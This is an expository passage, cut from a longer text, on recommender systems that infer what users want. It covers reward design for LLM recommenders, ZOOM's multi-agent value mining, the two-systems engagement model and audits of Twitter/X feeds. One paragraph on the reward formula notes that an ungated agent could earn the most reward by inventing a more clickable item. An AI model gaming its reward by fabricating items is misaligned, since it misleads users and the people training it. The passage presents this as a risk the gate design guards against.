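| Behaviour: predicting a response to the list | 960,862 | Clicks and orders | 52.2% AUC | 81.5% AUC |

Behaviour makes up 97% of the entries because the platform records it automatically. The other labels took more work. For instruction following, Zeng and colleagues found 2,000 answers that met every rule and had an LLM write 6,422 flawed versions, each breaking one kind of rule. For factual consistency and relevance, people labelled 2,000 examples and an LLM labelled the rest in the same way. On a sample of the relevance labels, the LLM agreed with human experts 77% of the time, and most disagreements were over borderline cases.

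A small model that Zeng and colleagues trained on the platform's own logs predicted whether a user would respond to a list with an AUC (area under the curve) of 81%. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gets 50%. General models without that training, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored between 45% and 52%, about chance, even though they had a detailed profile of each user with her age, occupation, spending power, past preferences and zodiac sign. These general models all date from 2025, so newer ones might do better.

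Accuracy alone would hide much of this. Users clicked nothing in 75% of the lists, so if the test has the same mix, a model that always predicts "no interest" would be right 75% of the time. The trained model was right 78% of the time. In a comparison of trained models, one with 14 billion parameters was less accurate on this task (43%) than one with 0.6 billion (70%). Zeng and colleagues suspect that the larger model fitted the quirks of individual users too closely.

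These results matter for any system that uses an off-the-shelf LLM as its profiler. The LLM can write a plausible summary of Mara that may be little help in predicting what she will click.

The five scores then have to become one reward. Zeng and colleagues combine them as follows:

R = C_inst × C_fact × (α × R_relev + β × G × (R_rank + R_beh))

C_inst is 1 if the answer follows the instructions and 0 if it breaks the required format. C_fact is 1 if the answer contains nothing fabricated and 0 otherwise. R_relev, R_rank and R_beh are the scores for relevance, ranking and predicted behaviour, each between 0 and 1. The gate G is 1 if R_relev is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise.

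Suppose Mara asks the video app for a clip on how volcanoes form. Let α = 0.4, β = 0.3 and τ = 0.5. These values and the scores below are invented.

| Answer | C_inst | C_fact | R_relev | R_rank | R_beh | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good clip about volcanoes | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.81 |
| A popular game clip | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| A volcano clip that doesn't exist | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

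The good clip earns 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.81. The game clip has better behaviour scores, but its relevance is below the threshold, so it earns only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Without the gates, the game clip would earn 0.62, and the invented volcano clip would get the most, 0.94. This is a danger in training because an agent that can invent items can always invent one that is more clickable than anything in the catalogue.

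The gate also gives Mara's request priority over the system's predictions of what she will click, because her log can only decide between clips that fit the request. If the service treated her Sunday answer as a standing request, most game clips would fail the relevance test however often she finishes them. A feed that plays without a request has nothing to measure relevance against, so its ranking would have to depend mostly on the behaviour scores. Near the threshold, a tiny error in the relevance model could change the score a lot. With the good clip's behaviour scores, an answer with a relevance of 0.50 would score 0.20, while one with 0.51 would score 0.65.

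When Zeng and colleagues trained an agent and added the rewards in stages, its score for predicting behaviour improved by 19% overall. The relevance reward accounted for 7.8%, while the behaviour reward contributed relatively little. They attribute this to the relevance reward ruling out unpromising answers early in training.

The behaviour models predict clicks and orders, neither of which measures satisfaction. An order for a meal that arrives cold counts as a success, as does a click on a restaurant that turns out to be closed. Someone who reads the list, remembers a place and walks there counts as uninterested. The benchmark also labels every displayed item that drew no click or order as "uninterested", whether or not the user scrolled far enough to see it. These items make up 77% of the about 4.2 million that the platform displayed.

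### Telling wants from errors

Better labels and more data would fix some of these problems, but not the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They split a person's behaviour into a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is the rule that turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer has to work out both from her behaviour alone.

Several combinations would produce exactly the same log for Mara:

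- She prefers games to science and usually chooses what she prefers.
- She prefers science, but autoplay and bright thumbnails keep her watching games.
- She prefers science and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.
- She has no preference at all and finishes clips out of habit.

The last two sound absurd, but we can't rule them out from the log. Any reward fits any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

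More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than the usual ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Some of those are harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the order of preferences unchanged. Others disappear when an observer watches a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The new ambiguity arises because people aren't perfectly rational. Whatever policy a system follows, some reward fits the person's behaviour but makes that policy fall short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

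When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and a planner. By this measure, the explanation that a person wants whatever she does is about as simple as possible, since it needs little beyond a description of what she does. A realistic explanation also has to describe her biases, including how strong each is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people are willing to pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

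We can't even use simplicity to distinguish a sensible reward from its exact opposite. One explanation of Mara's behaviour is that she prefers games and chooses what she prefers. Another is that she prefers to avoid games and chooses the opposite of what she prefers. Both predict the same behaviour, and the program for the second is longer only by the two reversals.

This argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting examples, that realistic explanations are always more complex. Their proof that any reward can fit any behaviour depends on neither the choice of language nor the conjecture. People work out what others want all the time, and often agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this only because they share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. A system that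 infers preferences also needs some of these "normative assumptions".

The most common such assumption is noisy rationality, which holds that people are more likely to choose the options they prefer. This rules out the possibility that Mara reliably does the opposite of what she wants. But it also treats mistakes as random, so a mistake she makes every night looks like a preference. Suppose she plans each evening to stop watching at ten and is still watching at eleven. A system that assumes noisy rationality would infer that she wanted to keep watching.

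A designer can instead build a particular bias into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to the immediate future. With that bias in the model, Mara's plan to stop at ten can count as evidence of what she wants, and her late nights can count as lapses. This works if the designer has chosen the right bias. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider promising a later approach that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person's systematic errors.

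Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but if we could see that she considered only the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. For a user like Mara, the nearest equivalent would be to ask why she watched a clip, which assumes that she knows and will say.

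Experiments can narrow the possibilities too. In the logistic model, suppose that autoplay adds b to the log-odds of finishing a game clip. From the log, the service can infer only that Mara's reward for games plus b equals 0.85. The service could turn autoplay off for a few weeks. If she then finishes 45% of the game clips and still finishes 50% of the science clips, her log-odds for games fall to −0.20, so b is 1.05 and her reward for science is slightly higher than for games. That result would show how much autoplay changes what she does. To conclude that she really prefers science, the service also has to assume that her choices without autoplay, rather than those with it, express what she wants.

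## How several agents infer a user's values

A reward model can predict that Mara will finish the next game clip without representing why. Some researchers want recommenders to infer the reason as well, since a person's values should change more slowly than her interest in a game. They mostly use the same evidence, which is what she watched, along with anything she wrote. But they have LLM agents interpret it, and some have the agents check one another's conclusions.

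### From a history to a list of values

In *Multi-agents based User Values Mining for Recommendation*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues propose ZOOM, a system whose agents read a user's history and choose from Schwartz's ten basic values. They released a first version in 2025, which is the source of the figures below, and a journal published the paper in June 2026.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a reader who clicks on a report of a violent crime out of passing interest, although benevolence is her core value. A recommender that knew this could avoid showing her more crime reports. They infer values from behaviour because questionnaires are expensive and few users complete them. For Mara, the system would work as follows:

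1. An LLM summarises every clip in her history. Chen and colleagues put the input limit of one of their models at 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves room for only two or three full items. If the summaries are still too long together, the system cuts some of them.
2. Two evaluator agents read the summaries, one in the order in which Mara watched the clips and the other in a shuffled order. LLMs can give an item too much weight because of its position, and a lasting value shouldn't depend on the order of a week's viewing.
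3. Each evaluator proposes Mara's values four times, under four decoding settings. A decoding setting is a rule for choosing the next token from the probabilities that the model calculates.
4. Each evaluator has a supervisor agent, which selects the best of its four proposals. One supervisor runs on Llama-3-8B and the other on Gemma-2-9B, two small open models.
5. The supervisors debate for up to three rounds. In each round, both read the previous answers and reply, and they stop once they agree.
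6. If they still disagree, a final supervisor reads the summaries and the last round of the debate, and decides.

This takes up to 17 model calls per user: eight by the evaluators, two for the initial selection, six in the debate and one for the final decision. Summarizing the clips takes additional calls, but a service can write one summary for each clip and reuse it for every user.

Summaries may remain useful even though newer models accept much longer inputs, because online LLMs often do worse at identifying values in long texts. *EAVIT*, another system for this task, therefore combines an online LLM with a locally trained model.

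The four decoding settings probably add little variety. Suppose the model gives "achievement" a 60% chance of being the next word and "benevolence" 40%. One setting keeps only the most likely words that together reach a probability of 50%, so it always writes "achievement". Another exaggerates the differences between probabilities and writes "achievement" 79% of the time. A third draws from the 20 most likely words and keeps the odds at 60 to 40. The last, beam search, develops two answers in parallel and favours the more probable one. Since all four use the same model and the same summaries, a misreading of Mara's history is likely to appear in several proposals.

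The supervisors may also have too little information. In Chen and colleagues' formulas, the two debaters receive the evaluators' proposals and each other's answers, but only the final supervisor also receives the summaries. If the prompts follow the formulas, a debater can notice that a justification is weak but can't check it against what Mara watched.

Chen and colleagues also treat a set of values as inappropriate if it contains both self-direction and tradition, because these belong to opposing groups in Schwartz's theory. That seems too strict, since one person can hold both values and feel the conflict between them.

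### From values to recommendations

The recommender already has a vector for Mara, so the simplest way to use her values is to turn them into a second vector and append it. Chen and colleagues found that this sometimes made the ranking slightly worse. They suggest that one vector may overwhelm the other if their lengths differ, and that the entries of the two vectors don't have comparable meanings.

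They therefore prefer a contrastive loss, a penalty during training that pulls each user's vector towards her own values and pushes it away from values that aren't hers:

penalty = −log [ exp(s / 0.1) / (exp(s / 0.1) + Σ exp(s_j / 0.1)) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between Mara's vector and the vector for her own values, and each s_j is its similarity to a vector for other values. Cosine similarity ranges from −1, when two vectors point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction. If s is 0.2 and there are three s_j, each equal to −0.1, the penalty is 0.14. If training raises s to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.007. Chen and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.01 or less and add it to the ordinary ranking loss, so predicting the next item remains the main objective.

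The comparison uses the value vectors least similar to the user's. These are the easiest to tell apart from the user's vector, so the penalty may become tiny before the recommender learns finer distinctions, such as the one between stimulation and hedonism.

With this method, the value list affects Mara's vector only during training. If she replaced "stimulation" with "self-direction" in her profile, her feed wouldn't change until the service retrained the recommender. Appending the values makes them an input, so her correction could take effect at once.

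### Agreement with annotators

Chen and colleagues tested ZOOM on PENS, a collection of news-reading histories from Microsoft, and on MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings. Neither dataset contains users' own accounts of their values, so human annotators assigned values to 50 users from each. Chen and colleagues treated those values as the correct answers.

The evaluation uses F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's values that the annotators also chose, and recall is the share of the annotators' values that the system found. Suppose an annotator gives Mara stimulation, achievement and benevolence, while the system gives her stimulation, achievement and hedonism. Two of the three values match, so precision, recall and F1 are all about 0.67, close to ZOOM's actual F1 score on the news data.

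| Version | F1 on news | F1 on films |
|---|---|---|
| Full ZOOM | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Without debate | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Without summaries | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Single LLM | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The annotators presumably saw only the users' histories, so these scores measure whether ZOOM interprets a history as another reader would. If Mara watches game clips for her cousin's sake, an annotator would probably still write "stimulation", and ZOOM would be scored as correct for making the same mistake. To find out whether she actually holds that value, someone would have to ask her or give her one of Schwartz's questionnaires.

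ZOOM scores about six times as high as the single LLM, but the single LLM was roughly at chance. Picking one of the ten values at random would score 0.10 on average if the annotators had also picked one, and 0.13 if they had picked two. The single LLM also had no summaries, so it may have received only a few items from each history. A fairer comparison would give one model all the summaries and prompt it once.

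The drop without debate is more impressive, but this version also lacks the evaluator that reads the shuffled history and the second supervisor, which uses a different model. Losing any of these could cause the drop. Chen and colleagues could separate the effects by keeping all eight proposals and replacing the debate with a vote. If the vote scored about 0.68 on the news data, the debate would be unnecessary.

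MovieLens users rate films from one to five stars, but Chen and colleagues turned every rating into the same positive signal. If ZOOM uses the histories in this form, a war film that a user hated counts as much as her favourite comedy as evidence of her values.

### The ranking gains

Chen and colleagues then added the inferred values to two existing recommenders. MoRec predicts the next item from a sequence of earlier ones, and EasyRec matches written profiles of users and items. The table gives the hit rate at 10.

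| Data | Recommender | No values | Values appended | Contrastive loss | Gain from contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | MoRec | 0.1226 | 0.1240 | 0.1280 | 4.4% |
| News | EasyRec | 0.0824 | 0.0816 | 0.0867 | 5.2% |
| Films | MoRec | 0.2586 | 0.2633 | 0.2725 | 5.4% |
| Films | EasyRec | 0.1957 | 0.2437 | 0.2749 | 40.5% |

Three of the four gains are small. On the news data, the 4.4% gain means that about 46 more of the 8,580 users had a hit. Chen and colleagues tuned the contrastive version, trying three weights for the penalty and five settings for the number of contrasting values, but left the original recommenders at their published settings. The tuning might account for part of a gain this small.

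The 40% gain is too large to dismiss this way. Chen and colleagues attribute it to EasyRec's written profiles, which are easier to align with written values, and to the richer histories in the film data. They may be right, but any well-written summary of a user's films might have helped EasyRec just as much. They could test this by replacing each user's values with a plain summary of her films, or with the values of a random stranger. If the gain remained with a stranger's values, it would have nothing to do with the user's own.

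A more basic problem is that all 24 reported NDCG figures, for the top 10 and the top 20, are lower than the hit rates allow. Chen and colleagues say that they hid only each user's most recent item. A hit in tenth place then gives that user an NDCG@10 of 1 / log₂(11) = 0.289, and a hit in a higher place gives more, so the average NDCG@10 can't be lower than 0.289 times the hit rate. For MoRec on the news data, the minimum is 0.289 × 0.1226 = 0.035, but the reported figure is 0.0161.

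Chen and colleagues must have computed the metric differently from their description, perhaps by hiding several items per user. With five hidden items, a single hit in tenth place contributes only 0.098, because the score is relative to a perfect list with all five at the top. The hit rate would then be the share of users for whom at least one of the hidden items appeared. The relative gains could still be right if every version was scored in the same way, but the absolute figures can't safely be compared with those from a test with one hidden item.

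### When a second opinion helps

ZOOM's design assumes that agents are more reliable when they agree, which is true under some conditions. Suppose two judges decide whether stimulation is among Mara's values. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They therefore agree 58% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 84% of the time.

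In the other 42% of cases they disagree. Choosing between them by coin toss would bring the overall accuracy back to 70%, while letting a third independent judge of the same quality decide raises it to 78%. So the second judge mostly helps by identifying the doubtful cases, and the system only becomes more accurate if it has a good way to settle them.

The benefit shrinks when the judges share errors. Suppose that in some fraction of cases they always reach the same verdict, right or wrong, and that in the rest they are independent:

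| Cases with a shared verdict | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 84% |
| Half | 79% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 70% |

Similar judges agree more often, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. ZOOM's supervisors run on different models, which should help, but those models were probably trained on much of the same text and may share stereotypes, such as that people who watch war films care about power. The debate also makes the supervisors less independent, since each reads the other's answer before replying. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs usually converge after several rounds of debate, but one may have adopted the other's answer without good reason. A service that uses agreement as a sign of reliability should therefore record the supervisors' answers from before the debate.

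Debate has an advantage over voting when agents can check each other's reasons. Suppose one agent claims that Mara values achievement, citing the tutorials she watches to improve her play. Another agent counts the tutorials and finds only two among the 42 game clips she finished. The first agent can then withdraw its claim, whereas in a vote the mistaken claim would have carried as much weight as a correct one. Both agents need access to the clips for this to work.

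Debate among judges cannot correct a misleading log. Suppose autoplay and the three-to-one mix of clips make Mara look like someone who values excitement above all, so each judge has only a 30% chance of being right about her. When two independent judges agree, they are right only 0.09 / 0.58 = 16% of the time, and their agreement makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. A judge with different evidence, such as Mara's Sunday answer or her viewing with autoplay off, would help more than another judge reading the same log.

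### Profiles that agents revise

ZOOM's agents all belong to the service's own pipeline, whereas AgentCF has agents for users and items, which revise written profiles. For example, Mara's agent might start with the profile "likes clear science clips" and have to choose between a clip about glaciers and a clip about a new game. If it picks the glacier clip but the log shows that she finished the game clip, her agent could add "also enjoys fast games" to its profile, and the game clip's agent could note that the clip appeals to some science viewers.

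The note on the game clip can then affect what other science viewers see, much as collaborative filtering passes information between users through shared item vectors. Xia, Kim and colleagues argue that most recommenders with LLM agents make too little use of patterns shared across users. They propose Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering, in which the way agents cooperate is modeled on collaborative filtering.

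Mara could read a written profile of herself and object to it. But if the system uses the log to judge which of the agent's guesses were mistakes, every revision moves the profile closer to what she did, and a line such as "wants fewer games" will look like an error for as long as she keeps finishing them. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo warn that incorrect summaries can distort a user's profile and that outdated memories can affect later rankings. They suggest judging an agent's memory partly by whether it improves recommendations and leaves out facts that no longer apply.

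### Values in book reviews

Users can explain themselves to some extent in their own writing. *On the Same Page?* (Doting, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines whether ordinary recommenders already reflect readers' values, using book reviews from Goodreads. The method uses the Personal Values Dictionary, which links each of over a thousand English words to one of Schwartz's values, and needs no LLM.

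A program counts how often words associated with each value appear in a reader's reviews. It scores each value relative to the reader's average, so a reader who uses many value words doesn't get high scores on everything. The program does the same for the descriptions of the recommended books, which gives two rankings of the ten values to compare.

Doting compares the two rankings with Kendall's τ_b. Ten values form 45 pairs, and a pair matches if both rankings place the same value higher. Without ties, τ_b is the number of matching pairs minus the number of non-matching pairs, divided by 45. If 27 pairs match and 18 don't, τ_b is 9 / 45 = 0.2. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ_b also adjusts for ties, which are common because all values that a text never mentions get the same score.

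Standard recommenders reached a weak positive alignment, defined on Doting's scale as a τ_b between 0.1 and 0.3, or about 25 to 29 matching pairs out of 45 if there are no ties. This suggests reading behaviour carries some information about values, or at least about the value words that readers use. Doting cites a study by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues in which people stated their own values and an LLM reordered their social media feeds to match. The new order had an average correlation of only 0.06 with the platform's. The studies covered different services and measured values differently, so the gap is hard to interpret.

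Doting also gave recommenders the readers' value profiles as an input, and alignment rose. But the paper used the same profiles to measure alignment, so the rise shows only that the recommenders used them. Alignment would have risen even if the profiles had described the readers' values badly.

The dictionary's scores may not measure people's values well. In earlier research, they correlated moderately with people's survey answers for seven of the ten values, and a person's scores at different times had an average correlation of 0.32. In Doting's initial test on poetry reviews, the average correlation between a reader's scores in different years was only 0.08. The groups of values also fell in the wrong places on Schwartz's circle, with self-transcendence opposite openness to change when it should be opposite self-enhancement. Poetry at first seemed to be the problem, but Doting's initial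 results from a wider range of Amazon book reviews were similar.

A more likely explanation is that people had written too little. The poetry data has just over three reviews per user, and the dictionary needs at least 200 words to work well. Doting therefore repeated the test with only those users who had written a minimum number of reviews each year. Chen and colleagues could test ZOOM in a similar way. They want to infer values because values are stable, so they could run the system separately on the first and second halves of a user's history and check whether it finds the same values in both.

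A word list can also misread a sentence, for example by counting "power" in a complaint about a power cut as a sign that the writer values power. LLMs use context, and de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski designed an LLM system that detects values in text and measures how strongly the text expresses them. It isn't tied to one theory of values, so it could record an aim that doesn't fit any of Schwartz's ten values. But a reviewer may praise a novel's portrait of ambition without being ambitious, and a system that reads only the review may be unable to detect the difference.

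### One reward for each value

ZOOM gives each user a list of values without specifying how to trade them off. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates two things a system has to learn. A value grounding function defines what promoting a value means in a given setting, such as which clips count as stimulating. A value system specifies how much a particular person cares about each value.

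In the simplest version, every value has its own reward, and a user's total reward is a weighted sum:

R_user(clip) = w₁ × R₁(clip) + w₂ × R₂(clip) + …

The rewards R₁, R₂ and so on can be the same for all users, while the weights are specific to one user, or to a group of similar users if each has only a short log. Suppose the service considers only stimulation and self-direction, and gives Mara a weight of 0.7 for stimulation and 0.3 for self-direction. All the figures in this example are invented.

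| Clip | Stimulation | Self-direction | Reward with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Reward with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game highlights | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Home science experiment | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Planning a solo climb | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The climbing clip ranks first with either set of weights, even if Mara has never watched anything about climbing. A model that had learned only "games over science" would have no basis for ranking it. The weights are also easy to change. If Mara says she wants more clips that help her do things for herself, the service can raise the weight for self-direction and check how the order changes.

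The rewards and the weights are hard to learn separately. If the service doubles every clip's stimulation reward and halves Mara's weight for it, all her predicted choices stay the same. The service can fix the scale by convention, but it may also have mislabelled the reward. The number it calls "stimulation" might measure how loud a clip is. The service therefore needs separate evidence about each value, for instance from people who say which of two clips is more exciting, regardless of which they would rather watch.

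Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer how much weight people give to different values from comparisons and demonstrations of behaviour. They treat behaviour as a sequence of decisions, each of which can bring several rewards at once. They evaluated the method in two simulated settings, where the true weights can be known and errors counted. Real logs are harder to use because autoplay could make a user seem to give stimulation a high weight.

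### One call or several agents

Running several agents costs more than running one, so they should produce better recommendations to justify the expense. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo tested whether they do, and their comparison was fairer than Chen and colleagues'. They had a single LLM call and several multi-agent pipelines predict the next item in several Amazon product categories, and kept the histories, candidates, prompts and metrics the same.

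On representative samples of users, the single call was Pareto-efficient, meaning that no pipeline matched it on every measure and beat it on at least one. The cheapest option can meet this standard easily, because a pipeline that ranks better but costs more doesn't count against it. The multi-agent pipelines weren't consistently better, which is the more useful finding. They helped mainly when a user's history was very diverse, and the designs that helped either divided the task into steps or combined several agents' answers.

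If nearly everything in a user's history reflects the same interest, a second agent will probably repeat the first one's conclusions. Separate steps may help more when the history is varied. If a user buys camera lenses, toddler shoes and books on Roman law, a single model call may follow the most frequent interest and neglect the others, while separate steps can first sort the purchases and then decide which group matters now. However, a varied history may also come from a shared account, such as the one Mara shares with her brother, and a combined value profile might then describe neither of them.

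Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo conclude that a service should use extra agents only where the improvement justifies the cost. If a service used 17 calls, as in ZOOM's longest case, for the 10% of users with the most diverse histories and one call for everyone else, it would average 2.6 calls per user instead of 17. But Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo's pilot measured how well a system ranked the next item, and inferring values could require more agents than predicting a purchase. Testing this would require users' own accounts of their values and, for comparison, a single model given the same summaries as the agents.

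## Why users do one thing and say they want another

Mara's log doesn't match her Sunday answer, and another agent reading the same log can't tell why. She may watch games on impulse and regret it later. She may have watched whatever the service showed her, or told the service what she thought sounded good. Researchers have worked out the impulse explanation in detail, and several teams have measured how far behaviour and statements diverge, but their measurements seldom settle which explanation is right.

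### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may be hoping that the host will move the bowl, even though he would go on eating if it stayed. The host, who sees only how much he has eaten, might conclude that he loves crisps and refill the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host would have seen the same behavior, but refilling it would have been a safe choice.

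Their model of an online feed splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.
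- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more. After that, further items are worth nothing to it.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time an item takes.

Under System 2, the user wants at least one item. They want a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of wanted items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). System 1 makes no difference during this time because the user would continue anyway.

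Once system 2 has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. She watches one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items. Therefore:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Each wanted item brings system 2 a net gain of v − W, and each unwanted item costs it W:

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

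System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If the expected net utility is negative, the user does not open it and both quantities are zero.

Let q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1. The user then wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. The unwanted items reduce this gain:

| p | Unwanted items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
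| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 (about 0.83) | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | None, as the user stays away | 0 | 0 |

When a designer raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, the user's net utility falls from 4 to 1, but the change looks like an improvement because sessions grow from 11 items to 14. Sessions are longest at 15 items, when the user gains nothing from visiting. If p rises any further, she quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only p, the value of p that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility.

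### Why a well-meaning platform still errs

The platform in this model tries to maximise users' utility, not to make money at their expense, but it observes only how long they stay, and sessions can get longer for good or bad reasons. Suppose better content raises q from 0.9 to 0.923 and p stays at 0.5. Sessions again last 14 items, so the platform can't tell the two cases apart, even though the user now wants 13 of the items and her net utility is 5.5 instead of 1.

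Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plugin working purely for the user would face the same difficulty if it reordered her feed according to her activity. So would a user-side agent that learned only from her log, because working for her wouldn't give it better evidence.

Engagement can mislead even when system 1 plays no part (p = 0). Ten instructional clips with a net gain of 0.5 each are worth 5 to the user. A padded series that teaches the same thing in 20 clips, with a net gain of 0.1 each, is worth only 2 but doubles the session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold system 2's interest for longer with items of lower value.

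Moreish content isn't always bad, because something that grabs the user's attention may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + p, net utility climbs from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of 9.7 at about p = 0.68. It doesn't reach zero until about p = 0.935, so a service that removed everything moreish would make this user worse off.

The model also covers feeds that mix different kinds of content. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the user behaves as if p, q and v were averages weighted by each kind's share of the feed. Suppose Mara's game clips have a p of 0.9 and her science clips a p of 0.5, and both have the same q and v as before. The service shows her three game clips for every science clip, so the feed's p is 0.8. An even mix would lower it to 0.7, which would shorten her sessions from 14 items to 12.3 and raise her net utility from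 1 to 2.7. With these invented figures, Mara is right to ask for fewer game clips, but a service that tested the even mix and judged it by session length would reject it.

Siding with system 2 is an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say any such inference needs. The model also assumes that users correctly estimate how much they will gain from a visit. A user who underestimates how long she will get stuck would keep coming back at p = 0.85, so the service would never see the warning sign of her quitting. Finding out how often real feeds resemble crisps requires measurement.

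### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten types of engagement, including reposting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

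In February 2023, 806 users in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that each person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Each participant then answered questions about these tweets, about 20 in all, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like that one when they used Twitter.

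The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the answers about chronological tweets.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
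| Reader's opinion of their own political out-group | −0.17 |

Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people also spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so for tweets in general, what users do is consistent with what they say they want. The audit is evidence of a gap only for political tweets, where users wanted the algorithm's choices a little less than the chronological ones.

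Readers reported feeling happier with the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because platforms test whether their algorithms bring users back.

In an analysis they had not preregistered, Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets by that person's answers. They scored a "yes" as 1, indifference as 0 and a "no" as −1, then made a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. By construction, this feed does at least as well as the others on stated preference, so its other effects are more informative. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

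But the hostility fell mainly because the new feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and tweets from the other side became rarer. Following what people say they want could therefore reinforce their existing views. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side didn't increase. They had only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had chosen, so a platform with a larger pool might get different results.

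The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit captured each feed at a single moment, so it can't show how a stated-preference feed would affect users over several months.

### What people endorse and what they argue with

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the feed on X, formerly Twitter, with people's values instead of their ratings of individual tweets. The researchers recruited 715 users in the United States in September and October 2024 and asked them how important each of 19 values was to them, using a refined version of Schwartz's list. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts participants followed, and calculated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked feed.

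The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, like Doting's τ_b. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and a correlation of −0.15 with the values the algorithm favoured. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

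Epstein and colleagues then looked at what participants did over the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 in both parties. Replies barely correlated with those values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), plausibly because people reply to posts to argue with them.

Replies made up 6.8% of these actions, but X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other action counted as much as a like, replies would carry about two thirds of the total weight. The algorithm could then learn to show people more of what they object to, which would prompt more objections and widen the mismatch.

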